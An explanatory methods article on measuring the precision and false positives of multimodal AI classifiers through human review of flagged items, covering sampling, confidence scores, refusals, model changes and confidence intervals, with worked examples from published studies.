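# Checking multimodal AI classifiers by human review of what they flag: precision and false positives

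## What is checked, and why reviewers start with the flagged items

A multimodal large language model (MLLM) takes images, video or audio as well as text and answers in text. Researchers who study social media, news and online harm use MLLMs to label collections too large to read by hand, for instance to find every protest photograph in a year of posts. The models make mistakes, so researchers check part of the output. In one common check, people review a sample of the items the model placed in a category, report what share belong there, and group the errors into recurring types.

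The models appeal to researchers because the collections are so large. In *From Codebooks to VLMs*, Prasse, Jung and colleagues (2026) estimate that people share more than 500,000 climate-related images on X each year. They list earlier manual studies of climate imagery, which covered between 350 and 1,869 images each. Their own collection holds about 1.2 million images, and even with hired annotators they obtained human validation for only 50,000, around 4%.

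### How a prompt becomes a classifier

A classifier is any procedure that assigns items to categories. The older way to build one for images is to train it on examples that people have already labelled, often thousands of them, and in social science such examples are usually scarce or expensive. With an MLLM, the researcher instead sends the model the item and a prompt, which is a written instruction. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the model is given no labelled examples for the task, although its developers trained it on a vast amount of general material.

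Weener and Chang (2026), in *The First Mass Protest on Threads*, used GPT-4o, a multimodal model from OpenAI, to classify 21,572 images from posts about Taiwan's Bluebird protests of 2024. They gave the model a detailed schema and decision rules but no examples, and required its answers in a fixed format. Levi, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *AI vs. Human Moderators*, used much simpler prompts to test video screening for advertisers. They turned each policy into yes/no questions such as "does the video feature alcohol?" and sent them with the video's title, transcript and pictures. In both cases the model returns text, and as Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, someone has to map that text to a fixed set of labels before it counts as classification.

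When a team writes a prompt instead of training its own classifier, it may have a million labels by the next morning but no human judgements to compare them with. Training would have required labelled examples, some of which the team could have held back as a test. Without them, the team has to check the labels afterwards and choose which items people will review.

### Four outcomes and five measures

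Suppose a researcher has 100,000 images from social media and wants to find those that show a flooded street. The researcher prompts an MLLM with a definition and a yes/no question, and the model answers "yes" for 2,000 images. These are the predicted positives, or flagged items. The other 98,000 are the predicted negatives, or unflagged items. At this point the researcher knows only these two totals.

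The researcher checks the model's label for each image against a reference label, which is a human judgement. This comparison has four possible outcomes.

| | Person: belongs to the category | Person: does not belong |
|---|---|---|
| **Model flags the item** | True positive | False positive |
| **Model does not flag the item** | False negative (missed case) | True negative |

"Positive" means only that an item falls in the category sought, even if that category is undesirable. In *K9-Bench* (2026), a benchmark built from videos of dogs, an MLLM's task was to reject unsuitable videos, so a true positive was a video that both the person and the model rejected.

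Five measures follow from the counts in the four cells, written below as TP, FP, FN and TN.

| Measure | Definition | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of flagged items that belong to the category | TP / (TP + FP) |
| Recall | Share of all items in the category that the model flagged | TP / (TP + FN) |
| False positive rate | Share of items outside the category that the model flagged | FP / (FP + TN) |
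| Omission rate | Share of unflagged items that belong to the category | FN / (FN + TN) |
| Prevalence | Share of the whole collection that belongs to the category | (TP + FN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN) |

A single model's precision can vary a great deal between categories. Gemini-3.1-flash-lite was the best of the models Prasse and colleagues tried, yet its precision was between 0.14 and 0.60 for the categories "rising temperatures", "sustainable energy" and "protest". At 0.14, about six of every seven flagged images are flagged wrongly. High precision in one category is therefore weak evidence of high precision in another.

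People most often confuse precision with the false positive rate. Suppose that 1,500 of the 2,000 flagged images show a flooded street and 500 do not. Precision is then 75%. Suppose also that prevalence is 2%, so that 2,000 of the 100,000 images in the collection show a flooded street. (This matches the number flagged only by coincidence, and the two sets overlap only in part.) The other 98,000 images are outside the category, so the false positive rate is 500 / 98,000, or about 0.5%. The 500 mistakes are a large share of the flagged images but a tiny share of all the images that don't show a flooded street.

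Some published papers report one minus precision as a "false-positive rate". *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026), a study of a text-only model that labelled programmers' conversations, gives a rate of 3.5% because 7 of 200 conversations that the model had called toxic were not. This calculation divides by the number of flagged items. *VESSI* (2026), which tests models on surveillance video, uses the standard formula and divides by all the frames that people had marked negative. The two papers' rates therefore measure different quantities, and readers can tell them apart only by checking the denominator.

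The omission rate, a less familiar measure, is the share of errors among the unflagged items, which nobody plans to review. *MELON* (2026), which presents a collection of long videos with written descriptions, used Gemini 2.5 Flash to screen 3,600 videos for inaccurate descriptions. The model flagged 617. People then checked 100 of the unflagged videos and found 97 free of errors, which puts the omission rate at about 3%.

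All of these measures also depend on what counts as one item. For *Donate or Create?* (2025), GPT-4o listed the things visible in each image, and the researchers checked its lists for 100 random images. Of the 673 words in those lists, 10 named something that was not there, so precision counted by word was 98.5%. If each of the 10 wrong words came from a different image's list, 10 of the 100 lists would contain an error.

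### Why the flagged items come first

Suppose the researcher with the flood images can have reviewers check 200 of them. A random sample of 200 from the whole collection would contain about four flooded streets at a prevalence of 2%, and reviewers would spend nearly all of their time confirming that the other images don't show floods. A sample of 200 flagged images would contain about 150 flooded streets at a precision of 75%. Reviewers would have to check about 7,500 randomly drawn images to find that many.

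Reviewing flagged items also turns up more false positives than reviewing random ones. The 500 false positives make up half a percent of the collection, so a random sample of 200 items from the whole collection would contain one on average, which is too few to sort into kinds. A sample of 200 flagged items would contain about 50.

A real case has similar proportions. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, studied how people on X use Grok, the platform's built-in chatbot, to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. They ran Qwen3.5, an open-source multimodal model, over 50,041 conversations in which Grok had produced an image. The model flagged 2,643. A person reviewed all of these and confirmed 1,526, a precision of about 58%. The confirmed cases were 3.05% of all the conversations, so a random sample of 200 would have contained about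 six of them, while 200 flagged conversations would have contained about 115. The reviewer read only about a nineteenth of the conversations, which reduced both the cost of the review and their exposure to distressing material.

Reviewers gain more from starting with the flagged items when the category is rare. In the collection of TikTok news videos used in *What Does the Model See?* (Pipal, Vogel and Wack, 2026), human coders found conflict in 14%. Two hundred random videos from that collection would contain about 28 with conflict, which is already a usable number. If a category covers half the collection, a random sample finds true cases nearly as well as a flagged one, so there is little reason to start with the flagged items.

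When a category is rare, a random sample also gives a poor estimate of precision, because few of the sampled items are flagged. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) audited the moderation service of Bluesky, a social network. The service combines image classifiers, fixed rules and human moderators, so it is not an MLLM, but the problem is the same. The researchers judged 1,000 random posts and another 1,000 that the service had labelled as harmful. Of the random posts, 27 were harmful. The service had labelled only six of the random posts, all correctly, which gives a precision of 100%. Of the 1,000 labelled posts, 837 were harmful, which gives a precision of 83.7%.

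The two figures need not agree exactly, because the researchers spread the labelled sample evenly over nine kinds of harm, which makes it different from the other sample. Six posts are also too few to settle the matter, since a service that is right 83.7% of the time will get all six right about one time in three.

### What the review yields, and what a labelled random sample yields instead

One result of reviewing flagged items is an estimate of precision, which researchers can use to decide whether the flagged set is usable as it stands. Fontana and colleagues found a precision of 58%, judged that their set was not usable as it stood, and treated the model as a first pass whose output a person had to clean. A team with 95% precision might reasonably accept the errors.

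The review also produces a list of the kinds of error, which is useful because precision measures the size of the problem but not its cause. Levi and colleagues describe a video titled "grass dealer", about a lawn care company, that two of their models placed in the category for drugs, alcohol and tobacco. If a reviewer finds a dozen mistakes like that one, slang is confusing the model, and the reviewer can try adding a line about it to the prompt. A dozen borderline cases probably mean that the definition is vague and needs to be clarified.

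The main alternative is to draw a random sample from the whole collection, have people label every item, and score the model against those labels. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, did this with 1,000 random Bluesky posts, of which people judged 2.7% harmful. Given the platform's full written policy, Gemini 3.5 reached a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 0.67. This design yields every measure in the table above, and the same human labels can be used to score any number of models, including future ones. Reviewers of flagged items have to start again with each new model or prompt, because the flagged items change.

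The weakness is again the small number of cases. The sample had about 27 harmful posts, so a recall of 0.67 means the model found roughly 18 of them, and a precision of 0.55 implies it flagged about 33 posts in all. Although two people read a thousand posts, with a third to settle disagreements, the estimate of precision is based on only about 33 of them. Perhaps 15 of those were false positives, too few to say which kinds of error are common.

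Researchers often work around this by using a test sample with a higher share of positives than the full collection. The 1,500 videos of Levi and colleagues include 823 positives. Pipal and colleagues drew their test videos so that conflict appears in 33% of them, compared with 14% in the collection. Such samples are good for comparing models or inputs, as both teams wanted to do. But because precision depends on prevalence, they are a poor guide to how many flagged items in the full collection will be correct. Pipal and colleagues explicitly decline to estimate prevalence in the collection from their sample.

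Reviewing only the flagged items leaves recall unknown, because nobody looks at the unflagged items, where the missed cases are. Some teams therefore combine designs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, drew 20,000 images at random from the 4.6 million that Grok had produced and had an OpenAI model score them all. The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) reports that people then reviewed by hand the images the model had flagged as likely to show a child. Before their full review, Fontana and colleagues had three people label 100 flagged and 100 unflagged conversations, which gave them some human judgements of what the model had not flagged.

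## How a model's answer becomes a flagged item

Reviewers judge the items the model has flagged, and those items depend on the researcher's earlier decisions. The researcher decides which parts of each item to send to the model, how to define the category, how to turn the reply into a label, and what to do when no usable reply comes back. Changing any of these decisions can change which items are flagged, and therefore the precision.

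*Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (Saffari and Pierri, 2026) is a good example because it tried several of the alternatives on the same videos. The study examined how much harmful material TikTok shows to young people in France, Italy and Sweden. The researchers set up accounts with stated ages of 13, 16, 19 and 40, used scripts to scroll and search, and collected 36,971 videos. They counted a video as harmful if it fell into one of 13 categories, such as gambling, self-harm and nudity, based on TikTok's own rules.

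Before labelling at scale, the researchers tested four models on a reference set of 300 videos, 25 for each combination of country and age. Two native speakers per country labelled each video independently, then settled any differences together. Their initial labels matched on 80.3% of the videos, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.54 (0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement). After resolving their disagreements, they classified 102 videos as harmful, about a third.

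### What the model receives

Saffari and Pierri compared three inputs. The text-only input was the video's caption and a transcript of its speech. The second added eight still frames, taken at equal intervals, to that text. The third was the video file itself ("native video"), without the caption. Only two of the models accept video files, so there were ten configurations in total.

| Model | Input | Precision | Recall |
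|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Text only | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Eight frames and text | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Native video | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Text only | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Eight frames and text | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Native video | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Text only | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Eight frames and text | 0.56 | 0.47 |
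| Mistral Large 3 | Text only | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| Mistral Large 3 | Eight frames and text | 0.43 | 0.44 |

For Gemini, adding frames raised both measures. With frames, it flagged 76 of the 290 videos for which it gave a usable answer. Of those 76, 52 were harmful and 24 were not, and it missed another 48 harmful videos. Its kappa against the reference labels was 0.17 with text only, 0.38 with native video and 0.42 with frames. The text-only precision of 0.49 is only a modest improvement on the roughly 0.34 that flagging every video would have given.

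The same change of input affected other models differently. Frames more than doubled Mistral's recall but lowered its precision. They more than tripled GPT-4o-mini's recall and barely changed its precision. People reviewing GPT-4o-mini's flagged videos would have found a similar share of false positives in both sets, although the text-only set left out nearly nine in ten of the harmful videos. Small differences in precision deserve little weight here, since the text-only figure for GPT-4o-mini is based on roughly 24 flagged videos.

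Saffari and Pierri then ran Gemini on a sample of the full collection, once with frames and once with native video. Among the 5,108 videos with a usable answer both times, it flagged 29.7% with frames and 33.6% with native video. When the videos were grouped by country and age, native video gave harm rates 3 to 12 percentage points higher within groups. In a breakdown of 3,417 videos, Gemini flagged 1,591 at least once but only 982 both times, so more than a third of the flagged videos were flagged with only one input. Nobody labelled this larger sample by hand, so we can't tell which input gave more accurate results. The native-video runs also lacked the caption, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of moving pictures.

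An earlier audit shows how easily a precision figure can mislead on this point. For *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok*, Xue, Corso and colleagues (2025) collected over 7,000 videos through accounts registered in Italy. They gave GPT-4o only the written descriptions, and gave VideoLLaMA3, a small open model, the videos themselves. Three Italian speakers labelled 100 of the videos and found 41 harmful. Against these labels, precision was 59% for GPT-4o and 58% for VideoLLaMA3.

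The model changed along with the input, so this comparison can't show whether seeing the video helps. A strong model with poor input may have matched a weaker model with rich input. Xue and colleagues also don't report recall, so the two models may have flagged very different numbers of videos. The GPT-4o-mini rows in the table above show two configurations with nearly the same precision but very different recall.

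Pipal and colleagues separated the two factors by running six open-weight models (which anyone can download) on the same videos, with nine kinds of input. They scored each combination by macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each category and averages the results. On seven features of news videos, such as whether the story is about conflict, scores ranged from 0.70 to 0.77 with native video and from 0.52 to 0.80 with extracted text. Three models did better with text and three with video, and sending both in one request rarely beat the better of the two.

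A model may also accept an input and make little use of it. When Pipal and colleagues removed the soundtrack, every model got worse at detecting hate, by 0.10 to 0.21, but the two Gemma models' results on the news features hardly changed. When prompted directly to detect music, those two models flagged almost none of the clips, although people had heard music in 72% of the full videos. A researcher who used a Gemma model to find videos with music would get a nearly empty flagged set, and checking its precision would not reveal why.

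The best input depends largely on where the evidence appears. Zhu and Gligorić (2026), in *Paying for Too Many Tokens?*, had GPT-4o-mini judge a character's sentiment in clips from the sitcom *Friends*. It was correct 61% of the time with the transcript alone, slightly more often than with the transcript and frames. For identifying the topic of TikTok videos, text and frames together gave 82% to 83% accuracy, compared with 71% for either alone. Some categories are hard to detect from text alone. In *A Multimodal Framework for Measuring Creator Communication on Short-Form Video* (2026), 18 videos received labels for visual symbols or clothing, and 11 of them lost those labels when the researchers removed the frames.

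Eight frames sampled from a one-minute video are seven or eight seconds apart, so a two-second shot can easily fall between them. This seems to matter little for news videos. Pipal and colleagues found that going from 16 frames to 32 changed scores by at most 0.01, and going down to four lowered them by at most 0.04. A category that depends on a brief moment is more likely to be missed. For models that take only images, Levi and colleagues picked frames at changes of shot, which helps with brief scenes. But they also cut every video to its first 60 seconds, so nothing later could cause a flag.

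### How the prompt defines the category

Saffari and Pierri gave each of the 13 categories a one-sentence definition. The gambling definition covers content that "promotes or facilitates" gambling, so a news report on gambling addiction should not be flagged. Xue and colleagues prompted with the same 13 category names but left out the definitions. A model given only the word "Gambling" is not told to exclude that report. The two audits' precision figures therefore reflect different prompts as well as different models and inputs, and neither team tried both prompts on the same videos.

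Prasse and colleagues ran that kind of test on climate images, with nine types of prompt and several paraphrases of each. Explanations and examples improved accuracy for four of their five sets of categories, most of all for the consequences of climate change. For the fifth set, image type (photo, meme, screenshot and so on), prompts with only the category names worked best. Telling the model to think step by step lowered accuracy in most cases.

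Paraphrases of the same prompt also gave different results. The 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 varied so much across paraphrases that its average fell below that of the 8-billion version. The order of the prompt's parts can matter too. When Pipal and colleagues gave Gemma 4 12B only the audio from news videos, it scored 0.69 with the audio before the instruction and 0.76 with the audio after it. A paper that describes its prompt without printing it therefore gives an incomplete description of the classifier.

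### From the reply to a label

Saffari and Pierri asked the model for a JSON object, a short piece of text with named fields, so that a program could read its replies. The fields held the verdict ("harmful" or "not harmful"), the main category of harm, and the model's reasoning. Only the verdict determined whether a video was flagged.

Precision would be much lower if Gemini also had to get the category right. Of the 76 videos it flagged as harmful, 52 were flagged correctly, a precision of 0.68. Its main category matched the annotators' main category in 15 of those 52, which would lower precision to 0.20. Accepting the annotators' second category as well would give 28 matches and a precision of 0.37. Most mismatches were between neighbouring categories, such as nudity and sexually suggestive content, so the verdicts are usable for counting harmful videos overall but much less so for counting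 any one kind.

Other researchers combine several answers into one label. Levi and colleagues flagged a video if the answer to any of their yes/no questions about a policy was yes. This rule catches more true cases, but it also accumulates the false positives from every question. Suppose a policy has five questions, and each wrongly gets a yes for 1% of harmless videos. If the mistakes fall on different videos, the rule flags 5% of harmless videos. Requiring two yeses would remove most of these false positives, but it would also miss videos that break only one part of the policy.

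### Confidence levels and thresholds

Models differ in how readily they answer yes, even when nobody has set a threshold. On the 1,500 videos in Levi and colleagues' study, GPT-4o had a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.83, while Gemini 2.0 Flash had a precision of 0.84 and a recall of 0.98. The inputs also differed, since GPT-4o received frames and Gemini received the video file. To control the trade-off between precision and recall, a researcher can ask the model for a confidence score, say from 0 to 100, and flag only the items above a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold removes items from the flagged set, so recall falls or stays the same, and precision rises if false positives are more common among the removed items than among those that remain.

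The model generates its score as text, in the same way as the rest of its reply, and nothing in that process guarantees that the score matches how often the model is right. A score of 90 means a 90% chance of being right only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the answers with that score are correct.

A model's confidence can be much higher than its accuracy. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMMU-Pro, a benchmark that combines text and images. All eight were overconfident on average. Mean confidence exceeded accuracy by 10.1 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 5, the smallest gap, and by 59.6 points for the worst model. These gaps were measured on exam questions, so they won't carry over to a content-labeling task like the TikTok audit, but they are a good reason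 not to assume calibration there.

Asking the model to reason first doesn't make its confidence reliable. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, compared the confidence of vision-language models with and without access to their own reasoning, and found that confidence depended very little on what the reasoning contained. A model could correct itself several times, reach a wrong answer and still report high confidence. Training meant to improve calibration sometimes made this worse.

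Scores also tend to cluster. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) cites an earlier study of text-only models in which most stated scores fell between 80 and 100. With scores like these, raising the threshold from 60 to 70 may barely change the flagged set, while raising it from 90 to 95 may halve it.

The scores are still useful for ranking. Choi and colleagues found that answers with higher confidence were generally more accurate, and they used confidence only to divide the answers into strata and had people check random samples from each. The same approach works for flagged items. If reviewers find that 60% of the items scored 90 were flagged correctly, the precision at that score is 60%, not 90%.

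### Refusals and unreadable answers

Some items never get a label. In Saffari and Pierri's 300-video test, Qwen's provider rejected 14 videos because the files were too large, and 23 requests to GPT-4o-mini failed because of a spending limit. Such failures have little to do with what the videos show, unlike blocks by safety filters, which respond to the content.

In the larger sample, Google's filter blocked about 1.1% of the videos sent to Gemini. Saffari and Pierri could trace 23 of the 64 blocks in the eight-frame run to a search keyword. The block rate was about 4.8% for videos found through nudity keywords, 2.6% for sexually suggestive ones, and below 1% for every other category they searched. Twenty-three blocks is a small sample, but the pattern fits a filter for explicit material. Because the researchers left out blocked videos, their harm rates are too low for the most explicit content.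 Reviewers of the flagged set can't notice this because the blocked videos aren't in it.

The 96 blocked or unreadable videos in that run had little effect on the overall rates. France's reported harm rate was 27.0%. It would be 26.5% if all 96 were counted as harmless and 28.4% if all were counted as harmful. Any team can do this calculation to see whether refusals could meaningfully change its results.

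Other teams count refusals as positives. Sharshar, Elgendy and colleagues (2026), in *Harm or Humor*, a benchmark of harmful jokes, treated empty replies from Gemini as "harmful", which affected under 1% of items. Selvanayagam and Kurti (2025), in *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?*, did the same with hateful memes and assigned each refusal a confidence of 0.9. In their case the model had refused 144 of 487 memes, among them a harmless and very common one showing Leonardo DiCaprio. When refusals are that frequent, the rule for handling them largely decides what gets flagged. (The paper's own precision figure is hard to use, because a table that should leave out the refusals adds up to all 487 memes.)

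Refusals can be even more common when the research subject is violent or sexual. In the text-only study *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026), models refused on average 44% of requests to code interviews with survivors of firearm violence. Some providers let users relax the filter, and Levi and colleagues switched it off where they could. Saffari and Pierri left it on, and think it should be switched off only with formal ethics approval.

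The program also has to recognise refusals. If it treats every reply other than "harmful" as a negative, refusals get mixed in with the unflagged items. The text-only study *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) searched replies for phrases such as "I cannot", counted anything under 50 characters as a refusal, and checked many of the matches by hand. The length rule works only when valid replies are long, since it would count a valid "yes" as a refusal. For short fixed answers, it is safer to accept only the permitted labels and count all other replies separately.

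### When the model changes

Providers replace their models often, and a newer model can flag a very different set of items. Sharshar and colleagues gave the same prompt and the same 3,701 English memes to Gemini 2.5 Pro and its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 81% of the openly harmful memes and 34% of those whose harm was implied, while Gemini 3 Pro caught 61% and 10.5%.

The published scores also imply that Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged about 780 memes, with a precision of about 0.77, and Gemini 3 Pro about 330, with a precision of about 0.86. If a team had measured precision on the older model and then switched to the newer one, its figure would have been too low. The newer model would also have flagged fewer than half as many true cases, but a new review of flagged items would have shown only the higher precision. Results on the same memes changed much less between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2,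 so the size of the change is hard to predict.

With an open-weight model, the team can keep the exact file, but the output can still vary slightly between runs. When Pipal and colleagues reran 50 videos with identical settings on the same hardware, 97.3% to 99.8% of the individual labels stayed the same, depending on the model. They advise researchers to archive the model version, the handling of frames and audio, the prompt layout and the outputs. With a provider's model, the saved outputs may be all that anyone can still examine a year later. If the team switches models, its old judgements still hold for items that both versions flag, but the newly flagged items need review.

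The precision of a fixed configuration can also vary between parts of a collection. Gemini with eight frames had an overall precision of 0.68, but its precision was 0.80 on the Italian reference videos, 0.62 on the Swedish and 0.50 on the French. These differences are partly due to prevalence, since about half of the Italian videos were harmful but only a fifth of the French ones. Saffari and Pierri later used the differences to correct their country rates.

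## Drawing the sample and computing precision

Precision can vary between parts of a flagged set, so a sample that covers some parts more heavily than others can give the wrong figure for the whole set. The researcher can correct for this afterwards only if they know how many items came from each part.

Suppose the researcher in the invented flood example rewrites the prompt, and the new version again flags 2,000 of the 100,000 images. Nobody yet knows how many of the 2,000 show a flooded street, and reviewers have time to check 200.

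### Listing the flagged items

The researcher first saves a complete list of the flagged items in a fixed order, with the account, the date and any confidence score beside each one. The researcher then checks the list for near-duplicates, because social media collections contain many copies of the same picture. Suppose 300 of the 2,000 flagged images are copies of one news photograph, some cropped or re-saved. A random sample of 200 would include about 30 of them, and reviewers would make the same judgement 30 times. Grouping the copies and judging the photograph once leaves more reviews for the other 1,700 images.

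How to count the copies depends on the question. Suppose the photograph shows a canal, and 1,445 of the other 1,700 images show flooded streets. If every post counts, precision is 1,445 out of 2,000, or 72%. If the photograph counts only once, precision is 1,445 out of 1,701, or 85%. The first figure suits a study of how many posts show floods, and the second suits a study of how well the model recognises them.

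Benchmark audits also run into duplicates. *PVFH-Bench* (2026), which tests vision-language models for mistakes about objects in images, audited 50 items from each of four tasks. Some tasks shared the same image and object, so it counted each repeated check only once. Items from one account can also be very similar without being copies, which affects the width of the interval (see below).

### Drawing at random

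The simplest method is to have a computer shuffle the whole list and give reviewers the first 200 items. The order depends on a starting number, called a seed. Anyone with the seed, the saved list and the same software can draw the same sample, so all three belong in the study's records. Choi and colleagues, for instance, published the seeds of their simulated audits.

Shuffling the whole list also makes the sample easy to extend, because reviewers can continue with item 201. The team should set the rule for extending it in advance, because stopping as soon as the estimate looks good tends to make the reported precision too high.

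*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) describes it as common to compare a model with experts on a convenience sample and then rely on the model alone. Someone who picks flagged images by eye will probably choose clear ones, and the first 200 by date might all come from one storm.

Taking the top-scoring items is worse, because scores often separate right answers from wrong ones quite well. *Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records with a Fine-Tuned Vision-Language Model* (2026) measured this for a model that transcribes handwritten forms. When one correct and one wrong field were picked at random, the correct one had the higher confidence 92% to 97% of the time. A reviewer who looked only at the most confident fields would see hardly any errors.

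*VERDICT* (Guan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows the size of the bias. Four programs, one of them a vision-language model, read drawings of molecules and voted on which molecule each drawing showed. All four agreed on 59 of the 263 test images, and the vote was right on 58 of those, or 98%. Across all 263 images, it was right on 196, or 75%.

A sample of low-scoring items has the opposite bias. These items are useful for finding kinds of error, but a team that reviews extra ones for that purpose should leave them out of the precision figure.

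### Items that nobody can judge

Reviewers can't check some sampled items because the post has disappeared, the video won't load or the picture is too blurred. If the researcher drops or replaces these items, the precision estimate describes only the items that reviewers could check, which may differ from the rest. Platforms remove posts that break their rules, so in a study of harmful content the missing posts may well be true positives more often than those still online.

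Guan and colleagues later used their programs to label drawings from published articles, and a chemist checked 200 of the labels on which exactly two programs had agreed. The chemist marked 183 as correct, 8 as wrong and 9 as impossible to score. The published precision of 95.8% leaves out those nine (183 of 191). Precision would be 91.5% if all nine were wrong and 96.0% if all nine were correct. Among 200 labels on which three or more programs had agreed, only one was impossible to score. Dropping the unscoreable labels may therefore make the two groups look more alike than they are.

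Unusable items can be a larger share of a small sample. For *Region-Guided Food-Package Evidence Extraction and Abstention-Aware Draft R3337 Screening* (2026), people examined every available photograph of 65 food products and still could not decide on five. The paper reports these five but computes its results from the other 60. If a paper gives the numbers confirmed, rejected and undecided, readers can work out the range of possible precision.

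### When to review every flagged item

Reviewing the whole flagged set removes sampling error, and for a small set it takes little more work than reviewing a sample. With 250 flagged items, a researcher who wants a margin of 5 percentage points may need to review about 152 of them. A full review also makes sense when individual items matter, such as when the team will publish the items or report the accounts behind them. And if precision is too low for the set to be usable, someone has to remove the false positives, as Fontana and colleagues did with their 2,643 flagged conversations about Grok.

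A full review yields a precision figure only if the reviewers record their first judgement of each item. *MInfoVisQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about information-rich images, used automatic checks that flagged 7,329 of its 8,960 items as possibly faulty. Two annotators divided all 8,960 between them, and each flagged item also got a second look. Faulty items were regenerated before being accepted, so the final acceptance count combines false alarms with repaired items and can't be used to calculate how often the automatic checks were right.

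### The interval around the figure

Suppose the researcher draws 200 of the 2,000 flagged images at random and reviewers confirm 170. The estimated precision is 170 / 200, or 85%. Another random 200 would probably give a slightly different figure, and a confidence interval shows how far off the estimate could plausibly be. If the sampling were repeated many times, about 95 of every 100 95% confidence intervals should contain the true precision.

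The formula in most textbooks is:

p̂ ± z × √( p̂(1 − p̂) / n )

Here p̂ is the share confirmed, n is the number reviewed, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, showed that this interval often contains the true share less frequently than its stated confidence level, even in large samples. When the true share is 0.5%, the 95% interval contains it 94.5% of the time with 591 observations but only 79.2% of the time with 592. These rates are the same when the true share is 99.5%, so the problem affects classifiers with very high precision.

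The trouble is that the textbook formula estimates the sampling variation from the observed share. If every reviewed item is correct, that estimate is zero and so is the width of the interval. The Wilson interval avoids this. For each possible true precision, it uses the variation that samples would have if that value were correct, and it keeps every value within z standard errors of the observed share. Solving for the two ends gives:

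( x + z²/2 ± z × √( n p̂(1 − p̂) + z²/4 ) ) / ( n + z² )

where x is the number confirmed. For 170 out of 200, this is (171.92 ± 10.08) / 203.84, or about 79% to 89%.

The third common method, the Clopper-Pearson or "exact" interval, comes directly from the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of correct items. Its lower end is the precision at which there would be a 2.5% chance of getting a result at least as good as the one observed.

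| Confirmed | Textbook | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 of 200 | 80.1% to 89.9% | 79.4% to 89.3% | 79.3% to 89.6% |
| 17 of 20 | 69.4% to 100.6% | 64.0% to 94.8% | 62.1% to 96.8% |
| 50 of 50 | 100% to 100% | 92.9% to 100% | 92.9% to 100% |

The methods nearly agree for 200 items. For 20 items, the textbook interval extends above 100%, which is impossible for precision. Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, or a similar one called Jeffreys, for samples of 40 or fewer. For larger samples, they also suggest the shortcut of adding two correct and two wrong items before using the textbook formula. This changes 170 correct out of 200 to 172 out of 204 and gives an interval of 79.3% to 89.3%, almost the same as Wilson.

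Brown and colleagues call the exact interval "wastefully conservative" for ordinary use because it is often wider than it needs to be. But it contains the true precision at least 95% of the time, whatever that precision is. The Wilson interval doesn't guarantee this, and for some true values very close to 100% it contains the true precision only about 84% of the time. The exact method is therefore better when a team has to promise a minimum precision, or when reviewers find few or no errors.

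Suppose reviewers check 50 flagged images and confirm all 50. If the true precision is p, the chance of this result is p⁵⁰. The team wants only a lower bound, so it can put the whole 5% risk on that side and set p⁵⁰ = 0.05. This gives p = 0.05^(1/50), or about 94%, so one in 17 flagged items could still be wrong. The same calculation gives a lower bound of only 61% for the Bluesky audit, in which six out of six labels were correct.

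When Guan and colleagues accepted labels that at least three programs agreed on, 135 of 137 were correct on their test images, a precision of 98.5% with a Wilson interval from 94.8% to 99.6%. But they had chosen this rule using the same images, which tends to make the measured precision too high. Their exact lower bound, corrected for comparing several rules, is 94.0%, and they treat this as the figure to rely on. A team that rewrites its prompt after reading the false positives faces the same problem and should measure the new version's precision on a fresh sample.

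### How many items to review

To plan a sample, the researcher can turn the textbook formula around:

n = z² p(1 − p) / e²

Here e is the margin of error and p is the expected precision. If the researcher has no estimate of precision, p = 0.5 is the safe choice because it gives the largest n. For a margin of 5 points, n is 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05², or 385 rounded up. If precision in a pilot is about 85%, 196 items are enough for the same 5-point margin. Halving the margin to 2.5 points roughly quadruples the sample, to 1,537 items at p = 0.5.

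These figures assume that the flagged set is much larger than the sample. When it isn't, the reviewed items make up a noticeable part of the whole and the researcher needs fewer of them. The finite-population correction is:

n′ = n / ( 1 + (n − 1) / N )

where N is the number of flagged items. With 2,000 flagged images, the 385 reviews fall to 323.

The correction makes little difference for very large sets. *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation* (Morin and Marttinen Larsson, 2026) describes a text-only task in which GPT-5 sorted 99,406 uses of the verb "consider" by meaning. For an expected accuracy of 96% and a margin of error of 1 percentage point, the basic formula gives a sample of 1,476 lines and the corrected one gives 1,454. Morin and Marttinen Larsson found 99.04% of those lines correct, but this figure is accuracy over all labels, not the precision of one category.

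Many papers use a sample size of 385, which applies to estimating one overall percentage from a simple random sample. *IncompeBench* (Clavié, Turner and colleagues, 2026) used it to check Gemini 3 Pro, which had listened to music clips and rated how well each one matched a search query. The model had rated about 128,000 pairs of clip and query on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (fully relevant). The researchers sampled 385 pairs across the four ratings and the different styles of query, and three people judged them without seeing the model's ratings.

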